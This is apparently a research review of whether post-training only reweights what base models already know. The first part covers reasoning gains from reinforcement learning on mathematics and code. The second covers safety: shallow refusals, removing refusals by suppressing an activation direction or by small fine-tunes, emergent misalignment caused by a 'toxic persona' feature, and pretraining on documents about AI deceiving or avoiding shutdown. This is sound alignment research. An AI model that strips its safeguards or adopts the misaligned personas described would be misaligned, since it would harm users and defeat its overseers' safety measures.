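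Pass@k tests the reweighting claim only indirectly. Under the reweighting formula, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, on every problem. Pass@k should then rise at every $k$. If pass@256 falls, training has lost some solutions, which ideal reweighting would never do. A rise in pass@256 is consistent with reweighting. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, pass@256 goes from about 2.5% to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

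### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics tests, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the technical problems in Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model's score was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and on problems with images, but those experiments started from models that were already fine-tuned.

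The team also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one training run. Omni-MATH is a collection of olympiad-level problems, and these results are for problems held out from training:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
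| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On both tests, the first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 (accuracy on a single attempt) and barely changed pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts). On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Trained models sometimes had a higher pass@256 than the base model. After 150 steps, the trained model was a point ahead on MATH-500, and the model trained with Reinforce++, one of six algorithms the team compared, finished slightly ahead on all three sets of problems. The large rise in pass@1 with little rise in pass@256 is a more robust finding than the base model's advantage at 256 attempts.

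The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed.

With this many attempts, lucky guesses are a serious concern. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes get right without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and from the trained model for four of six. The sample is small, but the base model wasn't succeeding by luck alone.

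They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. The base model assigned these solutions about the same average probability per token as the likelier of its own solutions. This supports the probability reading better than token rankings do, because it concerns whole responses, but they checked only two problems.

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect an expansion in reasoning ability.

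### Why training can lose solutions

GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, gives each answer in a group the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ the group's average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, every advantage is zero if all the answers are wrong, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts yields a correct answer in only about one in 625 groups of 16. The hardest problems, where there is most to gain, therefore contribute least.

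*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on problems a model already sometimes solves can lower pass@256. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%, so more training can't raise it. The training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, and rarer ones can disappear. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

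During the same training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. The team concludes that the model made real gains even though the total number of problems it solved fell. A falling total can hide gains, but a base model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time, so another batch of samples from the base model might have solved some of the same problems.

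### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overrates base models because it counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO version, the pair that Meng and colleagues used for token swaps. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times.

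The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized its answers. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, easier tests on which the base model also found correct solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

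The AIME 2025 result is good evidence that some of the base model's successes after many attempts are lucky, but any estimate of how many depends on the judge, a small model. It may approve DAPO's orderly solutions more readily than a base model's messy ones, and at 1,024 attempts a single approval is enough to count a problem as solved. Wen and colleagues also report results that required all the judge's verdicts to agree, and they checked some verdicts by hand, but neither precaution rules out a consistent bias toward tidy writing.

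They also prove that rewarding correct answers promotes correct reasoning, as long as correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. If those two chances are $a$ and $b$, and the model currently reasons correctly in a share $q$ of its attempts, the average advantage of correct reasoning in a large group approaches

$$\frac{(1-q)(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

This is positive whenever $a>b$, so correct reasoning becomes more common. But the theorem covers only reasoning the model already produces. If $q$ is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The mechanism Wen and colleagues propose is therefore a kind of reweighting, even if pass@k underestimates the benefit of RLVR.

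### Better sampling instead of training

If RLVR mainly makes likely solutions likelier, a sampling method that does the same should give similar results without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole responses from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution,

$$p_{\text{sharp}}(y)\propto p(y)^4.$$

Raising the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power makes a response that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature also sharpens probabilities, but one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three responses with 20% each. With an exponent of 2, sharpening whole responses raises the first opening's probability to 57%. Sharpening only the choice of opening lowers it to 31%, because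 the second opening starts with 60%.

Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution exactly, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program picks a random point in the text so far, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep whichever version the base model assigns a higher probability. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows the accuracy of a single final response. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, whereas HumanEval is a programming test and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

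| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Karan and Du's sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Lowering the base model's temperature alone produces more than half of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, and Karan and Du's method produces about 86% of it. The method uses no information about which answers are correct, so the extra ability must come from the base model. That ability is also usable, because the method returns one answer, whereas a high pass@256 still requires someone to pick the right answer out of hundreds. Comparing a trained model with a base model sampled in the ordinary way therefore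 exaggerates what training adds.

Sharpening works only where the base model's most likely solutions tend to be right. On GPQA, it improves Qwen2.5-7B about half as much as GRPO does. Where a model is confidently wrong, sharpening should make it wrong more often, whereas training with a reward for correct answers can reduce those errors.

### Rewards that contain no information

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics.

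Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same treatment, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, a rule that limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, may favor tokens that were already likely and so strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in a style that resembles computer code. The second is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. The third is that strong models from any family can benefit, since some models other than Qwen have also gained and the bias from clipping looks too small to matter.

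Two other studies address how a random reward could help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Presumably, the instruction prompts useful habits, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

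This matters for the other evidence because much of it comes from Qwen2.5 models, including Karan and Du's best comparisons and the 13-number updates. Gains on an older test may show that training brought out a habit or memory specific to Qwen. Yue and colleagues' results depend less on Qwen because their study also included a Llama model.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, sees the success of reinforcement learning as the strongest support for his elicitation view. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. Most teams start the season with these and improve the car all year through aerodynamics and other systems. His main argument is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives much better results than developers once got by fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, which would be surprising if the model had to learn the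 mathematics from scratch.

The number of problems understates the amount of training, though, because the model attempts each one many times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Lambert also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. With most models nobody can tell, because the pretraining data are either secret or too large to search thoroughly.

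### Problems the starting model never solved

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if it runs for long enough. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The gains were reportedly largest where the starting model was weak. That could explain part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, whose base models already solved most problems on several tests, leaving little room for improvement.

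A newer example is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programs into conditions that a computer can check. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 attempts, while the SFT model it started from solved 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed one that the SFT model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more samples from the SFT model might close some of it. The paper's description of its sampling is also unclear, since it mentions 64 and 32 samples per problem, which are too few to estimate pass@256 with the standard formula.

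In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did not fully solve any of the chosen problems in the sampled attempts. Each problem had several automatic tests, so training began with partial credit for passing some of them. Training then switched to rewarding the model only for passing all of them. After the switch, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved to nearly 100%. This improvement is hard to describe as making a common behavior more common. Partial credit was important because it gave the model something to learn from before its first complete success.

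Demonstrations can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems. The student had needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve 10 of them, and the other 10 were just beyond what it could solve in 256 attempts. The student trained on these solutions, then practiced by reinforcement learning, and the team ran this cycle three times. Across five models, most of them already fine-tuned, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This isn't evidence about reinforcement learning alone, but it does suggest that the limits Yue and colleagues found depend partly on the training method, since solutions to a few dozen problems were enough to raise them.

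### New combinations of familiar skills

A base model may be able to produce each step of a solution yet almost never complete it. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. A trained model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it in 54% of attempts. The knowledge reading of the hypothesis would then be true, because the base model could already produce every step, but the probability reading would be false, because the complete solution was extremely unlikely before training.

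Experiments conflict on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills in new ways. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got better results with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not practiced, though they remained weak on some lopsided structures.

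Much of the difference may come from what the training rewards. The *OMEGA* models never practiced problems that needed both skills, whereas every Countdown problem requires combining operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average accuracies, so they don't show how often the base models could already solve such chains.

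The model also seems to need some initial success at combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. A model that had seen two-part chains during SFT then learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. A model that had learned the same skills without any chains didn't improve. The paper notes a conflict with Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The two results would be compatible if Yuan and colleagues' model already combined the skills occasionally, because reinforcement learning can reward even rare successes.

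However, SFT on separate skills may prepare a model for reinforcement learning better than SFT on complete examples. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared SFT on combined tasks with SFT on the same number of examples of the separate skills. After reinforcement learning on combined tasks, the models trained first on separate skills did better.

### Models with known pretraining data

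To know whether a skill is new, researchers need to know what the model was trained on before. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models (100 million weights) entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

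On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's accuracy was near zero. The largest gain was 42 points, but the gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the model's existing ability.

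Because all problems share the same weights, rewards on problems with 12 operations can make correct solutions to problems with 18 more likely. This answers the theoretical argument in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model's distribution already contains. The argument is right for a single problem that the model never solves, because no correct answer ever earns a reward.

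In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the model could solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations after reinforcement learning.

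Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used more natural data. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and other material, and tried reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in the runs that worked (some early ones failed). It raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when SFT came first. They conclude that SFT limits exploration and so causes the narrowing that others have blamed on reinforcement learning.

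SFT can't be the whole explanation, because many of Yue and colleagues' models had no SFT either, and their pass@k still fell below the base models' at large $k$. The number of attempts also matters. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@32 of only 28% on it, so a higher pass@32 after training may just reflect greater reliability. The team's results on pretraining are more informative. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning, while a model four times as large gained no more than the original. The base model's pass@k also predicted its performance after training fairly well.

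### Larger models and usable ability

Most of these models have 32 billion weights or fewer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The early rise may partly reflect better use of existing ability, since base models tend to answer briefly and the team gradually raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The team also writes of unlocking "dormant" abilities, and thinks that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining.

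*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that open base models with 35 and 120 billion weights can solve difficult problems without post-training or worked examples, though only occasionally.

It is harder to say how far these results apply to the frontier systems that proved major open problems in 2026. Those systems had much more post-training than the models in these experiments, so a plateau after a few hundred steps on a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the frontier systems' limits. Their proofs don't show what reinforcement learning contributed either, because the systems also had stronger base models, tools and a lot of computing time for search. A fair test would give each system's base model the same tools, computing time and proof checker.

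Even if a base model eventually succeeded in such a test, the ability might be useless in practice without training. A pass@256 of 92% helps only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can pick out the correct answer. Without such a check, a model that is right 1% of the time will almost always give the user a wrong answer. On the 20-step task, a base model that takes the right step half the time needs about 40 tries at single steps if a checker can confirm each step before the next. If the checker can test only the finished solution, the model needs about a million complete attempts.

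## Refusals, character and values after fine-tuning

Any language model that can write English can write "I cannot help with that," even if it cannot solve a hard mathematics problem. Models therefore have less to learn from safety training than from training in mathematics, so the superficial alignment hypothesis should fit safety training well, and it mostly does. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and safety training makes those refusals far more common. But refusals are also easy to undo, and a little training on bad examples can bring out bad conduct just as easily.

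### Refusals before safety training

In *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built on them. They generated each reply by always choosing the most likely next token, and counted it as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. Since the base models' refusals consisted of their most likely tokens, refusing was already common before fine-tuning, as the probability reading of the hypothesis requires.

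One commenter found this unsurprising, because assistants in ordinary text often refuse harmful instructions. A base model writing dialogue for a villain's henchman would probably refuse less often.

The pretraining data complicate the result because two of the models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may include ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Alibaba had put instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen 1.5's successor. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) left a newer Qwen base model out of its safety tests because the released version already included safety alignment.

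The third model, LLaMA 1, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and when the researchers pushed it to refuse more, it often replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A commenter tested Pythia, an older base model, which refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain format and 100% when the prompt described a polite assistant, though many of the latter refusals also cited a lack of ability. "I don't know how to do that" is common on the web, and scoring replies by their opening phrases doesn't separate it from a refusal made because the request is harmful.

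### One direction in the activations

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the network's activations. The direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding $r$ to a chat model's activations makes it refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing it stops most refusals.

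The LessWrong researchers calculated this direction for each base and chat model, then tested both versions in the base models. Adding it raised the base models' refusals to more than 88% of harmful requests. Suppressing it almost eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, so their base and chat versions seem to share a mechanism that fine-tuning strengthened. Suppressing it didn't work in the LLaMA 1 base model, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed this model's mechanism more. The evidence for reweighting is therefore strongest in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, whose pretraining text probably contained the most assistant-like refusals.

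### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the effect of safety training in the text of the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. Qi and colleagues then supplied such openings to base models and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged what share of the replies was harmful:

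| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so a five-word opening is enough to make a base model about as safe on this test. The base models had learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Like Lin and colleagues' token comparisons, this test doesn't measure how likely the base model was to begin with a refusal, but the LessWrong experiment does.

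Neither experiment shows how a model learns which requests to refuse. In *Response Tuning*, An and Kim (2024) fine-tuned base models on responses alone, much as Hewitt and colleagues did, and the tuned models still refused unsafe requests. Because the training never paired a refusal with the request that prompted it, the models probably learned which requests are harmful during pretraining.

Qi and colleagues also compared the base and chat models' next-token predictions along the text of harmful answers. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Some decline would occur anyway, because models grow more certain as a text goes on. The pattern still matters for safety. Cutting the probability of a harmful reply's first token from 50% to 0.1% makes the whole reply 500 times rarer, even if the model's predictions after that token don't change. Such a model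 will do well in ordinary safety tests, but if a reply gets past the point where the model usually refuses, the model will continue much as the base model would.

Ordinary training does little to correct this. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then refuses, and a model that always refuses at once never produces a bad continuation for RLHF to penalize. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues add that early tokens get a stronger training signal, partly because they influence every later prediction.

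Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, proposed a version of the hypothesis for safety. They proposed that safety training teaches a model that would otherwise comply to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it some standard ways to refuse. This is narrower than Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis, which covers the format of every reply. Li and Kim traced the safety behavior to about 1.3% to 1.4% of the network's units. They also probed the models' internal states for signs of the choice, though they consider that evidence necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis. The rule for choosing could be very complicated, but An and Kim's result suggests that pretraining has already supplied most of it.

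### How refusals come undone

A small amount of further training can undo most of a chat model's refusals, and even training on harmless material can weaken them. Repairing the damage can also take little training. Chen and colleagues, who made base models refuse by retraining only the output layer, report that the same kind of correction can restore safety that later training has damaged.

Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why such changes are so quick. They score a model by the probability that its reply is acceptable, and derive how a step of SFT changes that score. Each step raises the probability of the tokens in the training examples and lowers that of the tokens the model currently favors. They call the second effect the rebound force. In the simplest version of the theory, it equals

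$$-p_+\sum_i a_i^2\;+\;p_-\sum_i b_i^2 .$$

Here $p_+$ is the chance that the reply will be acceptable and $p_-$ is the chance that it won't. The probability that token $i$ comes next is $a_i$ in acceptable replies and $b_i$ in unacceptable ones.

Suppose 90% of a model's replies are acceptable and its unacceptable replies are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. If all the acceptable replies open with the same token, the force is $-0.9+0.01=-0.89$. If they are also spread evenly over ten opening tokens, the force is $-0.09+0.01=-0.08$. A model should therefore lose its refusals much faster if it has learned one stock refusal than if it has learned to refuse in many ways.

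Experiments on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters fit this prediction. Huang and colleagues first trained the models to give safe replies and then trained them on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. It fell faster when the first stage used a fixed refusal template than when it used varied refusals, even when the second stage used only ordinary instructions. Likewise, models trained to misbehave soon recovered when trained on benign data. The researchers couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size, so they present the results as consistent with the theory rather than as proof of it.

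Ji and colleagues argued earlier that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining. The formula for the rebound force does not assume this tendency, since it depends on the model's current predictions and has no term for its predictions before fine-tuning. A quick return to old behavior is therefore weak evidence that the base model's character persisted through fine-tuning.

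### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Their training set, as described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response that had a security flaw. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world.

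Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open chat models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in one field, then sampled 30 responses to each of eight unrelated questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and incoherent ones didn't count as misaligned. The shares of misaligned responses were:

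| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

No model exceeded 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields. The change to the weights can also be tiny. Turner and colleagues, cited by Vetter and colleagues, reproduced the effect with rank-1 updates.

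Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was just as susceptible, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing earlier safety training.

They also produced it by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. They take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", since a grader's score carries so little information, and suggest that the model may already represent it. But as the substitution cipher showed, a behavior being easy to specify isn't enough to establish that the model already represents it, so the better evidence comes from inside the network.

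Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. It learned about 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned versions. Some reasoning models wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

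Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in their four models. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its responses misaligned, a higher rate than any of the fine-tuning produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. These results support the view that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from text.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, to find where such characters come from. They found stories of villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. This may be because the answers take the assistant's place and so show how the assistant behaves, which a story about a villain does not. The style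 of machine-written text may also matter.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implies and that surface features of the data, such as response length, may account for part of it. In its experiments, internal changes swung back and forth during training whether the model was getting better or worse, which counts against a stable internal signature. But models still cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery after the researchers equalized response lengths. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that bad behavior spreads less from tasks the model has learned less well.

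### Post-training as a choice among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, turns the same idea into a general account of AI assistants. During pretraining, a model learns to write many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, because some characters would be more likely than others to give the reply in that example.

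Bayes' rule shows how this could work. For a malicious character and a careful one,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{example})}{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{example})}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})}\times\frac{P(\text{example}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{example}\mid\text{careful})}.$$

Suppose the careful character starts out 1,000 times as probable as the malicious one, but the malicious one is ten times as likely to slip a flaw into someone's code. Three examples of flawed code then make the two equally probable. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters are about equally likely to write it, so the examples hardly change the odds. This is consistent with experiments in which researchers rewrote the training prompts to request insecure code and found that the same responses no longer made the model broadly misaligned.

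If the rule held literally, thousands of examples should make one character almost certain, but Vetter and colleagues' models were misaligned in at most 35% of their responses. A careless or sarcastic character would also fit the examples, which may partly explain why the rate wasn't higher. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities over existing characters.

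They report one experiment that does not fit it well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for a harmless task or for help with mass poisoning. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions for text outside the Assistant's turns.

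Post-trained models also have some internal features that their base models lack, many related to refusal or the chat format. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is. They don't know how complete their account is, and think it may describe models less well as developers do much more post-training.

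### Changing the text about AI

If the Assistant is a character drawn from pretraining text, different text should produce a different Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary data, and the second from data with most text about AI removed. For the third and fourth, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. These systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

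The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action for an AI, on matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not the second. The base models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
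| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is hardly a sign of bad character, and the rise to 51% takes the model roughly to chance. The fall to 9% is much better evidence, especially since it carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

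All four models then went through the same post-training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The difference may have lasted because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse and toxicity rather than deception or seeking power. This post-training didn't override the effect of the pretraining text, but post-training aimed at those behaviors might.

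After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one, so such text does not necessarily produce a bad assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

Adding half a billion tokens of the good documents at the very end of base training had nearly the same effect as adding ten times as much throughout, with rates of 15.2% and 13.2% after post-training. The models were small, were tested on multiple-choice questions, and had no RLVR in their post-training. Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

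### Making good conduct last

If a model has learned both a careful character and a malicious one, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can bring out either. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That is encouraging for a developer who notices the problem, but it also means that neither character is very stable under further fine-tuning.

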